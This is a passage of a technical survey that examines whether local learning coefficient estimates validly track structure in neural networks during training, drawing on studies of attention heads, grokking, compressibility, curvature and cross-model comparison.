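*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ways to narrow the measurement. The weight-refined LLC freezes all but one component of the network, such as an attention head, and measures how the volume of low-loss settings shrinks for that component alone. The data-refined LLC covers the whole network but computes the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to measure how precisely one head's weights have to be set to predict code.

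The refined LLCs of a model's components can add up to more or less than the full LLC, depending on how the components interact. For example, consider two weights, both at zero, with a loss of (w₁ + w₂)². If we freeze either weight, the loss is quadratic in the other, so each has a refined LLC of 1/2. The full LLC is also 1/2, because the weights can move by equal and opposite amounts without changing the loss. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂², freezing either weight at zero means the other has no effect on the loss, so both refined LLCs are 0, but the full LLC is still 1/2.

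Wang and colleagues tracked the estimate for each of the sixteen attention heads in the same kind of language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The heads' curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. Automatic clustering of the curves produced the same groups as a separate classification by function, which used tests such as switching a head off and seeing which predictions got worse. Apart from the previous-token and induction heads, most were multigram heads, which predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. In the second layer, the estimate tended to be higher for heads that memorised more multigrams and lower for heads that can be described by a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets.

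This helps explain why the induction circuit added less to the estimate than word pairs and phrases did. For these heads, the metric seems to track how much material is memorised more than how sophisticated the mechanism is. A compact but dangerous algorithm of the kind a safety team might look for would add little to the estimate.

Code contains many repeated names and patterns, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on ordinary text, and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one was clearly higher on code. They inferred that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When they switched off each head separately, the head with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.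 This resembles the "constructive non-invariance" of Edwards and Wirth, because a difference in scores that follows from a theory supports the measure.

Wang and colleagues also used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple multigrams. On this text, the values for first-layer multigram heads began to fall during LM3, while those for second-layer heads rose. These opposing changes could explain the small net change in the whole-network estimate. Wang and colleagues suggested that the first-layer heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to helping the second layer predict more complex ones, such as nested brackets. To test this, they interfered with the signals that one second-layer head received from the first-layer heads. This began to harm that head's predictions of nested brackets at about the expected time.

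The new circuit was still developing in LM5, the stage in which the earlier study had found nothing significant. Refined measurements can therefore locate changes that the overall curve hides, and lead to specific predictions that researchers can check with other methods.

However, selecting the same weights and using the same data doesn't guarantee that a component's value means the same thing throughout training. Switching off one first-layer head at step 8,500 harmed one set of multigrams, but at the end of training it mostly harmed bracket matching. Because the head's function changed, which is gamma change within a single component, a rise in its value between those points would not measure more of the same function.

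The problem of slope also affects the data-refined LLC. Its definition requires that no nearby setting of the selected weights gives a lower loss on the chosen data. There is no reason to expect a network trained on a mixture of text to be at such a minimum for code alone, so part of the difference between its LLC estimates on code and on ordinary text could come from the slope. Wang and colleagues have some confidence in the order of their estimates, for example that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true value, but they do not claim that the absolute values are accurate.

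### Structure that forms and fades

A network can also replace one method with another. Carroll and colleagues studied this in regression transformers with about 2.65 million weights. They drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of one rule in some runs and 32,768 in others, and put no limit on the number of rules in one run. With a finite list, the network can memorise the rules and find the one that best fits the examples. It can also use ridge regression, a general method that works for rules outside the list but is slightly less accurate for those on it.

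With short lists, the networks memorised from the start. With 362 rules or more, they learned the general method and kept it. With 16 to 128 rules, they first moved towards the general method and then shifted to memorisation, so their performance on new rules worsened while their training loss kept falling. That performance peaked at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128.

At the end of training, the memorising networks had lower estimates than the general solution when the list was short and higher estimates when it was long, so a low or high estimate does not consistently indicate memorisation.

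The curves during training are harder to interpret. For some of the shorter intermediate lists, the estimate spiked around when the network began to switch away from the general method. For longer lists the spike was weaker or absent, although the network made the same kind of switch. Carroll and colleagues point out that these later switches happened close to or during a decline in the estimate that affected all their models. That decline may be the same collapse that Hoogland and colleagues saw, and it could have hidden a rise from memorisation.

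The same behavioural change can thus visibly move the estimate in one run but not in another, depending on what else is happening in the network. A rise or fall also doesn't show whether the network has improved or got worse. The estimate rose in LR2 as a network learned to handle new problems, and it rose here as networks lost some of that ability. In grokking, where a network moves from memorising to a general rule, losing a memorised solution can lower the estimate.

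### Drift without a transition

An informal experiment from 2026, with results posted online while a manuscript was still in preparation, tested more directly whether changes in the estimate indicate new structure. It used the toy model of superposition, the kind of small autoencoder that Chen and colleagues had studied. They had found that the model's solutions often arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon, and that these polygons influence the course of ordinary training.

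Only about a quarter of 20 seeds showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix (roughly the number of dimensions it uses) from about 1.81 to 2. In runs with a clean jump, the estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But features had emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the estimate responded to the later change in rank. A researcher who took it as a signal of feature formation would have dated that formation too late.

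The author then varied the sparsity of the data, which in this model normally means the probability that a feature is absent from an example. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represents only two features and no transition occurs. The estimate still drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, the standard setting, though it should have drifted little if drift were a sign of circuit formation. The author concluded that general changes during training dominate the estimate, and that it is useful only alongside other measurements.

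This is a serious problem for anyone who treats drift alone as evidence of a new circuit. But comparing the amount of drift at sparsities 0.3 and 0.7 assumes that one unit of the LLC estimate means the same thing at both. Each feature is present in 70 percent of examples at 0.3 and only 30 percent at 0.7, so an error in representing one feature adds about 2.3 times as much to the average loss at 0.3. If most curvatures are well below the sampler's cut-off, the estimate is proportional to curvature, and the same weight changes would produce 2.3 times as much drift at 0.3. Errors that arise only when two features are present together would count 5.4 times as much. The difference in units could therefore account for much or all of the threefold gap in drift, although it would have little effect if most curvatures were far above the cut-off.

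At a sparsity of 0.3, the network still had to learn to represent its two features even though its rank did not jump, and a measure of complexity could reasonably rise as it did so. The comparison between the jump and random points within a run is easier to interpret because the data and the network's architecture stay the same. It supports the claim that the estimate tends to be elevated when this particular transition happens cleanly, but it does not justify inferring a transition from an elevated estimate.

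## Do other measures agree with the learning coefficient throughout training?

One way to test a training metric is to track a second one beside it. Suppose two scores depend on the same construct C, as a₁ + b₁C and a₂ + b₂C, and neither relation changes during training. Leaving out random error and eliminating C gives

score₂ = (a₂ − a₁b₂/b₁) + (b₂/b₁) × score₁,

so checkpoints from every stage should lie on one straight line. If the relations are increasing but curved, the line may bend, but the scores should never move in opposite directions. When they do, either one of them has changed its relation to C or they depend on different things.

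Agreement is harder to interpret, especially when both scores rise steadily. A child's height and vocabulary both grow between ages 4 and 12, so they correlate strongly, though neither measures the other.

### Compressibility

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with how coarsely they could round a model's weights. They tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order.

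Their theory starts from the volume law. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume about h^d. The loss stays within ε of its original value if the cell around the checkpoint fits inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. Comparing the volumes gives h^d ≤ ε^λ. Since a grid with spacing h has about 1/h levels, recording one weight takes log₂(1/h) bits, and so

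bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

A higher LLC therefore requires a finer grid. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. For example, if the loss is w₁² and w₂ is unused, the region is a long strip, and a square cell must be narrower than the strip to fit. That takes twice as many bits as the formula gives.

Urdshals and colleagues clipped extreme weights, rounded the rest to evenly spaced levels, and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. They chose 0.5 because the curves of loss against number of levels bend sharply near there, and other tolerances gave similar results. In each model, this minimum number of levels rose linearly with the LLC estimate over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98.

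However, the linear fits cover only part of training. The checkpoints start at step 2,000, which leaves out the period when slope probably distorts the LLC estimate most, and end at step 90,000, because the original runs seemed unstable after that. Two of the smallest models also lack the step 90,000 checkpoint because the rounding procedure failed there. Urdshals and colleagues left some of the remaining checkpoints out of the fits without giving a rule for the choice. The high R² is therefore evidence of a stable relation over only part of training.

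The plots also show the number of levels, although Urdshals and colleagues describe the relation in their introduction as linear in bits. Under the formula, equal rises in the LLC multiply the number of levels by equal factors, so three evenly spaced LLC values might need 16, 32 and 64 levels, rather than the 16, 32 and 48 that a straight line would give. The difference is hard to detect over a narrow range. At an LLC halfway between the values that need 40 and 50 levels, a straight line gives 45 levels and the formula gives 44.7. A good linear fit in levels is therefore compatible with the theory but doesn't confirm the form of the relation.

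The formula doesn't explain the size of the numbers either. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the predicted number of bits is λ/d. This is at most one half, because the LLC (λ) is never more than d/2, but even two levels take one bit. The actual LLC estimates are in the hundreds, so for a model with billions of weights the formula predicts less than a millionth of a bit. The formula is for vanishingly small tolerances, and half a nat is evidently far too large.

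The slope of the line should also be inversely proportional to the number of weights, which would make it about 490 times shallower for the largest model than for the smallest. Urdshals and colleagues fit each model separately and don't test this. A test would have been hard to interpret because they also changed the step size, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest. They compare only checkpoints of a single model with fixed settings, because they assume, without testing it, that the choice of temperature doesn't distort comparisons between training steps. This assumption is a form of measurement invariance.

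Other ways of degrading the weights gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, models with higher LLC estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the relation flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size also gave the expected pattern. The pattern was less clear when they added noise of the same size to every weight, which they attributed to the weights changing in magnitude during training. This raises a concern about the LLC estimate, because its localisation penalty also ignores the weights' magnitude and, of all these tests, equal-sized noise most resembles what the sampler does.

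The biggest weakness is that the critical number of levels and the LLC estimate share a trend over training. The critical number looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC estimate, because the estimate rises with training. Almost any quantity that rose smoothly would have fitted well. Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints would be a much harder test.

The two might also agree for the less interesting reason that both depend on curvature. Rounding weights to a spacing of Δ produces errors with a variance of Δ²/12, so in a quadratic landscape it raises the loss by about Δ²/24 times the Hessian trace. A strongly localised LLC estimate is also proportional to the Hessian trace. If curvature fully explained the agreement and the range of the weights stayed fixed, the number of quantisation levels would grow with the square root of the LLC estimate. Over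 a modest range, this relationship would again look nearly linear.

On the other hand, sampling and rounding disturb the weights by very different amounts. At the inverse temperature of 30 that Urdshals and colleagues used, an estimate of 100 means that the sampler raised the loss by 3.3 nats, almost seven times the tolerance for rounding. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that under standard localisation the sampler moves each weight by several times its own magnitude. The two procedures still put a model's checkpoints in nearly the same order, which is somewhat reassuring.

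### Curvature in the regression transformer

The LLC estimate does not consistently move with curvature. Hoogland and colleagues tracked two Hessian statistics in their regression transformer, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. The curvature statistics and the LLC estimate showed all four possible combinations of rising and falling.

| Training steps | LLC estimate | Curvature |
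|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to about 20,000 | Rises | Rises |
| About 20,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Falls |
| 40,000 to about 120,000 | Falls | Falls |
| From about 120,000 | Falls | Rises |

This pattern could not occur if both measures had a stable, increasing relation to a single construct. Hoogland and colleagues attribute it to Hessian statistics weighting the few steepest directions so heavily that they hide the finer changes in degeneracy that affect the LLC.

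They also report that the Hessian statistics miss three of the four stage boundaries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they used the LLC curve to locate the boundaries. If they had used the turning points of the curvature instead, the LLC estimate would have missed some of them. A fair comparison would need a list of internal changes identified without either metric. The curvature's turn at 20,000 steps might even have been informative, since the network had begun to simplify some of its components before its LLC estimate peaked at 40,000. Nobody seems to have checked whether the turn and the simplification are connected.

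### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly early on but does badly on new examples for a long time, then improves on them abruptly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace through grokking in 100 networks that differed only in their seeds. The task was addition modulo 53, in which 50 + 10 gives 7 because the count starts again at 53. Each network trained on 40 percent of the 2,809 possible pairs.

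They estimated the trace of the Hessian H with Hutchinson's method because writing out the full matrix would take a lot of compute. The method computes v·Hv for a random vector v, which on average equals the trace. They used 100 random vectors at each checkpoint.

The LLC estimate and the trace rose together, peaked before the networks generalised, and then fell together. After accuracy levelled off on both the training and held-out pairs, the estimate kept falling until it plateaued, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, was simplifying the internal representation while making the landscape steeper in the directions still in use.

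In this task the LLC estimate also closely followed the loss on the held-out pairs, although Cullen and colleagues computed it from training data alone. The pattern held when they varied the modulus, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay. It is less clear whether the estimate predicts how long grokking takes. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on the same kind of problem. Of these, 168 grokked, and the change in estimated free energy was only weakly related to the length of the delay.

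### A changed relation, or two different quantities?

The late divergence could mean that the LLC estimate and the trace reflected the same construct until the networks had generalised, and that one of them then stopped reflecting it in the same way. It could also mean that they always measured different things, which happened to move together for a while.

The second reading needs no change in either measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 directions each have a curvature of 1, and later half are completely flat and half have a curvature of 3. The soft count's estimate depends on the chosen cut-off, which is the curvature at which a direction adds one quarter to the estimate. The cut-off is about 0.17 with Cullen and colleagues' settings and 10 with those of Urdshals and colleagues.

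| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| True LLC | 500 | 250 |
| Estimate with a cut-off of 0.17 | 429 | 237 |
| Estimate with a cut-off of 10 | 45 | 58 |

The trace adds up curvature, while a weakly localised estimate of the learning coefficient roughly counts the stiff directions. If the network ends up with fewer but steeper directions, the trace rises and the estimate falls, as in the late stage of grokking. The opposite change, to more but shallower directions, would produce the pattern seen in the regression transformer after 20,000 steps, when the estimate rose and curvature fell.

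The last row of the table gives the first reading some support, though. With a cut-off of 10, the estimate rises along with the trace even though the true LLC has halved. Ji and colleagues derive the soft-count formula too. If a network's curvatures grew from far below the cut-off to far above it, the estimate would go from tracking the trace to counting directions, even with the same settings, and the relation between the two indicators would really change.

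A polynomial of degree d has an exact LLC of (d + 1)/2 on any interval, because it has d + 1 coefficients and two different polynomials never agree over a whole interval. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to data on three intervals and got estimates below this value, with the lowest on the narrowest interval. Low curvature explains this better than his suggestion that restricting the inputs creates extra degeneracy, since restricting them can't create any exact degeneracy here. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average square of x¹⁰ is about 0.00000005, so changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ barely changes the loss, and the sampler can vary it almost freely. Narrowing the interval lowers the curvature, which lowers the estimate without changing the LLC.

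### Attention heads and circuits in Pythia-1B

Comparing geometric measures with one another can't show which of them follows the network's mechanisms. Ji and colleagues therefore first identified a circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, for example to close "( [" with "]" before ")". They found its five stages by altering the outputs of components and observing the effect on the model's predictions. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) at all 154 published checkpoints.

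To remove the slope problem, they replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. The second derivatives of this divergence form the Fisher information matrix, which replaces the Hessian. They also kept the perturbations small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

Changes in a component's Fisher trace between adjacent checkpoints tended to accompany changes in its causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. This test is more demanding than the compression study's, because two curves can both rise over training without their step-by-step changes agreeing. But much of the correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the trace is a poor guide to which component is changing.

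The count of constrained directions, which is the estimate at high inverse temperature, was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in causal effect across all components, but not the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit. This may be because each direction adds at most one half to the soft count, so once a component's directions are stiff, the count can rise only slightly as the component becomes more important. If so, the same increase in causal effect would raise the count when a component joins the circuit but not afterwards, which is a failure of metric invariance.

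The study covers one skill in one model, Pythia-1B, which had not mastered the skill by the end of training. The model predicted the right closing bracket only 59.5 percent of the time, mostly because it opened a new bracket instead.

### Local volume

The LLC is the rate at which a volume shrinks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, estimates the volume itself, without the Langevin sampler. Starting from the checkpoint, the procedure picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the average KL divergence reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. For a network with d weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions.

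The exponent makes this average hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction that extends 1 percent further than another counts more by a factor with about 134,000 digits. Rare, long directions therefore dominate the average, and a random sample almost never includes them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the imbalance, but most of their estimates are still lower bounds. They also weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, because a completely flat direction would otherwise make it infinite. They estimate that a network drawn at random from Pythia-31M's starting distribution has about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving like the trained model.

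During the training of Pythia-31M, the local volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. We would broadly expect the volume to shrink if complexity was rising. But Urdshals and colleagues saw a smooth rise in estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) except in the Pythia models with 14 to 70 million weights, so the two measures probably don't agree in detail for Pythia-31M.

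Scherlis and Belrose trained one copy of an image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but the smaller one from about 30,000 steps. They attribute the larger volume to the poison slowing the network's learning at first, and the smaller volume to the poison later making it overfit. A team that had learned from early checkpoints to associate poisoning with a large volume would have misidentified the poisoned network at late checkpoints.

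The volume also implies an LLC of 15.5 million for Pythia-31M, whereas the sampler's estimates for Pythia models are in the hundreds. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the volume changed roughly as the cutoff to the power d/2, as it would if the network had no degeneracy. They suspect that the high value comes from using KL divergence or from weighting by starting weights.

The method itself may also contribute. In a quadratic landscape, nearly every random direction has some component along a stiff one, so r grows as the square root of the cutoff, and r^d as the cutoff to the power d/2, regardless of how many directions are flat. Scherlis and Belrose show that without their correction, a typical sample reflects the harmonic mean of the region's squared widths rather than the geometric mean, which determines its volume. That harmonic mean is inversely proportional to the trace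 of the Hessian. An uncorrected volume estimate therefore depends mainly on average curvature, as do a strongly localised LLC estimate and the effect of fine rounding. The corrected estimates for Pythia-31M were higher but changed in parallel with the uncorrected ones. Any agreement between these measures may come from their shared dependence on curvature.

### Susceptibilities and influence functions

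Two other measures describe how a network responds to its data. A susceptibility is the rate at which the average of some quantity φ(w), taken over the localised posterior, changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. If the shift changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, differentiating the average with respect to h and dividing by −nβ leaves a covariance, so that with the usual sign

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

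A Bayesian influence function is the rate at which the same kind of average changes when one training example i, with loss ℓᵢ, counts slightly more:

influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

If φ is the loss on another example, this measures how training on the first example affects the second. A negative value means that it helps.

Susceptibility and influence are both covariances over weights near a checkpoint, and researchers estimate them with the sampler they use for the LLC. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines a local susceptibility with a Gaussian penalty around the checkpoint so that SGLD can estimate it for a single network. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of SGLD with adaptive step sizes and describes influence as a generalised susceptibility. If the chains are too short to explore the soft directions, or drift towards lower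 loss, the LLC estimate and both covariances are all wrong. A simultaneous jump in all three therefore doesn't independently confirm that the network has changed.

Slope affects the covariances too. On a uniform slope, the localised posterior has variance 1/γ in every direction, so the influence between examples with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ is −gᵢ·gⱼ/γ. Large gradients, which may occur during rapid learning, can therefore make the influence large regardless of the degeneracy.

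Lee and colleagues predict that influence can change sign during training and peak at transitions. If the posterior is split between two solutions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance between two examples' losses gains an extra term. To calculate it, take the difference between the two solutions' losses on each example, multiply the two differences together, and multiply the result by p(1 − p). For differences of 2 and 3, the term is 1.5 when p is 0.5 but 0.54 when p is 0.9. However, the prediction applies to a posterior that covers both solutions, and a sampler held near one checkpoint may never reach the second.

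They therefore also tested influence without the sampler, in a small linear network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. An exact calculation, the sampler, and retraining the network with one example left out all gave similar curves. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, and hindered it once it was separating mammals from birds. Leaving an example out for a short period had the largest effect when the example's influence was at its peak.

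*Patterning* does something similar with language models. It uses susceptibilities to find the tokens most involved in the induction circuit, then changes their weight in training to alter how the circuit forms. Retraining can reveal errors that two estimates from the same sampler would share.

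## Can estimates be compared across architectures, scales and training objectives?

Applying lessons from small networks to a frontier model means comparing estimates from models that differ in size, probably in architecture and data, and sometimes in training objective. The theory of the local learning coefficient (LLC) guarantees comparability in only a narrow set of cases, which doesn't cover any of these differences.

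### What coordinate invariance covers

The LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse, but it can change if either the coordinate change or its inverse isn't smooth. Suppose a network outputs wx and the correct output is always zero. The loss is proportional to w², so the LLC at w = 0 is 1/2. If we replace w with u³, the network can still compute exactly the same functions, each with exactly one value of u. But the inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so it isn't smooth there. The loss is now proportional to u⁶, and the LLC at u = 0 is 1/6.

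Changing a network's width or depth changes the number of weights, and no smooth invertible map connects spaces of different dimensions. The LLC could still stay the same, for instance if the extra weights had no effect, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a rule that shows how extra hidden units can change the LLC. Suppose a network has one input, one output, H hidden units and the activation function tanh, all its weights are zero, and the correct output is always zero. If H is the sum of the first n odd numbers, which are the powers in the expansion of tanh, then the LLC is n/2. The LLC is therefore 1/2 with one hidden unit, 1 with four (1 + 3) and 3/2 with nine (1 + 3 + 5), although all three networks compute the same function. In general the rule gives only an upper bound, but it matches the known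 exact values for networks with one input.

Extra depth can change the estimate without changing the LLC. If the network outputs w₁w₂x instead of wx, and the correct output is again zero, the LLC at the origin is still 1/2 but the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2. At the inverse temperature that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language models, the higher multiplicity biases the estimate downward by about 0.3.

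Changing the dataset changes the loss, which can change the LLC. If one input is always zero in a dataset, the weights attached to it add nothing to the LLC, but on data where that input varies, each may add as much as one half. Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial", so two estimates at different temperatures may reflect different patterns in the same text.

An LLC estimate can change under a change of coordinates even when the LLC does not, because the localisation penalty depends on distances in weight space, which the new coordinates alter. For example, a network that outputs uvx, with a loss of (uv − 1)²/2, computes the same function at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1, and the LLC is 1/2 at both points. But the loss's curvature across the curve of minima is u² + v², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. With the two-layer language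 model's settings, the soft-count formula gives an estimate of 0.15 at the first point and 0.48 at the second.

The localisation radius fixes the spatial scale of the measurement, so Cai warns against treating it as a purely numerical setting and recommends stating it and checking whether the curve keeps its shape at other radii. Cai scales the radius with the typical size of the weights, which helps when a normalisation layer makes their overall size irrelevant. Doubling all the weights then quarters the curvature, and doubling the radius exactly compensates. But this scaling makes the comparison in the example above worse, because the typical weight is about seven times larger at the second point. The estimate there would rise to 0.50, while the first would stay at 0.15.

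### A wider network with the same behaviour

The best-studied change in width is in the small network that Cullen and colleagues trained on addition modulo p. The network receives two numbers, each encoded as a one-hot vector of length p. Each of its K hidden units squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and p outputs combine the results.

A hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, or 3p in all. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one of the 3p directions has no effect. If all the others matter and no two units duplicate each other's effects, each adds one half to the LLC:

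λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

With p = 53, each hidden unit adds 79 to the formula's result, so the formula gives 40,448 for a network with 512 hidden units and 80,896 for one with 1,024, though both solve the task.

The theorem behind the formula holds only if the network solves the task exactly, with no unit at zero and no special coincidences between the units. The architecture must also have as many independent directions as the simple count suggests, and K(3p − 1) must be smaller than the number of coefficients in the network's quadratic functions. For p = 53 there are 300,563 coefficients, which allows up to 1,902 hidden units. Cullen and colleagues call the result a generic reference value because a trained network may break these conditions. If the network effectively uses only some of its hidden units, they replace K with the number it uses.

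The theorem treats every coefficient as affecting the loss, but the task has only 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each. The loss therefore depends on the weights through at most 148,877 numbers, and at an ordinary exact solution the LLC can't exceed half of that, about 74,400. The formula's value for 1,024 hidden units already exceeds this limit, but the LLC still nearly doubles between the two widths.

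Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimates rose linearly with width, although networks of every width generalised. They infer from this that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant units added. This is plausible, but the estimator used only the training pairs. In their main experiment these were 40 percent of all pairs, which would lower the ceiling on the exact LLC to about 29,800 at either width. If the width experiments used a similar share, the exact LLC of the training loss would have stopped rising at about 380 hidden units, and a steady rise beyond that would have to come from curvature at the sampler's scale.

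If the construct is the number of weights that need precise values, the wide network may simply have more of them. If it is the complexity of the network's method of addition, the comparison fails unless wide and narrow networks use different methods. In either case, an alarm threshold learned at one width would be useless at the other, because doubling the width changes the LLC by tens of thousands without changing behaviour.

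The same theory also shows how easily the model being measured can change unnoticed. For a network that has only memorised its training pairs, Cullen and colleagues derive an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. With 1,024 hidden units, that is between about 2,800 and 27,100, well below the 80,896 for the general solution. Yet the LLC they measure falls, rather than rises, as the network moves from memorising to generalising. The formulas give the opposite order because the one for memorisation treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones, while the one for the general solution counts both. They describe different models, so comparing them doesn't show which solution is simpler for the full network.

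### Settings that suit one model and fail on another

Ideally, a researcher comparing estimates from two models would use the same sampler settings for both. But settings that work on one model may fail on the other, and tuning them separately puts the estimates on different scales. Hoogland and colleagues had to choose settings for two language models that differed only in whether they had one or two layers of attention heads.

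| | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 3,091,336 | 3,355,016 |
| Localisation strength γ | 300 | 100 |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Step size | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Cut-off γ/nβ | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Curvature above which chains diverge | about 48 | about 180 |

The last two rows follow from the settings if the landscape is quadratic. If the two-layer model has any direction with curvature above 48, its chains would diverge under the one-layer model's settings. Under the two-layer model's settings, the weaker pull might let the one-layer model's chains escape to lower loss.

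When each model has its own settings, a direction with a curvature of 4.6 adds 0.25 to the two-layer estimate but 0.125 to the one-layer estimate, even with perfect sampling. No single conversion factor can correct for this, because the gap depends on the curvature. The two models are about as similar as two language models could be, with the same data and vocabulary and almost the same number of weights.

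### Ways to put models on a common scale

Dividing the LLC by the number of weights seems a natural correction, but whether it works depends on the architecture.

| Network | Weights | LLC | LLC per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 1 hidden unit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tanh, 4 hidden units | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Tanh, 9 hidden units | 18 | 1.5 | 0.083 |
| Quadratic, 512 hidden units | 81,408 | 40,448 | 0.497 |
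| Quadratic, 1,024 hidden units | 162,816 | 80,896 | 0.497 |

The division removes the effect of width for the quadratic networks, as long as the formula holds, but it overcorrects for the tanh networks and makes the widest one appear the simplest. In language models, the number of weights also depends heavily on the vocabulary. About 2.56 million of the two-layer model's 3.36 million weights convert tokens to and from the model's internal representation. With a standard vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the model would have nearly eight times as many weights but the same number of attention heads. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary also made the first plateau in their LLC curve more prominent, because individual word pairs are more common when the vocabulary is smaller.

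Ranks are safer than absolute values within a single network. Hoogland and colleagues recalculated the estimates for eight checkpoints of their regression transformer with a slightly different loss that better fits the theory's assumptions. The checkpoints stayed in the same order, although the value for the last one changed. But ranks can still be wrong when comparing networks with different settings. If the one-layer model had 150 directions with a curvature of 4.6 and the two-layer model had 100, the one-layer model would have the higher LLC but the lower estimate, about 19 compared with 25.

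One could instead compare the shapes of the curves, which requires only a stable, increasing relation between the estimate and the quantity it measures within each network. But similar features of two curves can correspond to different events. At step 900, the one-layer model moved from word pairs to longer sequences, as the two-layer model did. This is the first stage boundary on the two-layer model's LLC curve but the second on the one-layer model's, because the one-layer estimate fell between steps 400 and 900. Matching the first plateaus of the two curves would therefore pair different points in learning. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the fall closely. It could be a real difference between the models or an effect of their different sampler settings.

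Aligning checkpoints by loss instead of training step accounts for different speeds of learning, but two networks can reach the same loss in different ways. The induction circuit needs two layers, so a one-layer model that matched a two-layer model's loss would have to do so without it. Loss per token also isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers.

Estimates can be checked against exact values and upper bounds. If an estimate is above a proven upper bound, for example, the sampling or the assumption that the network is at a minimum must be wrong. But the rule for three-layer networks assumes a smooth activation function and a network that can represent the true function exactly, and with two or more inputs it can give a bound above the exact value. There is no similar result for transformers. Even an exact value would apply only to the limit that defines the LLC, so it would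 not make two estimates with different cut-offs comparable.

### Behavioural phases that models share

Matching networks by stage requires markers that don't come from the metric under test, and behaviour can supply them. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network), each trained on one of two text datasets.

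At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to each of tens of thousands of English words in context with three simple predictors: the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding one to four words, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence. The sentences did not appear in any of the models' training data. In every model, predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences, while the resemblance to the shorter ones weakened. Together, the three predictors explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions.

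Michaelov and colleagues trained six seeds each of a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onward, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures.

Researchers could compare the LLC estimates of two models at the point where each model's predictions most closely match word-pair frequencies, even if the models reach that point at different training steps. They should use this peak rather than a fixed level of resemblance because larger models' predictions move further from short-sequence frequencies later in training.

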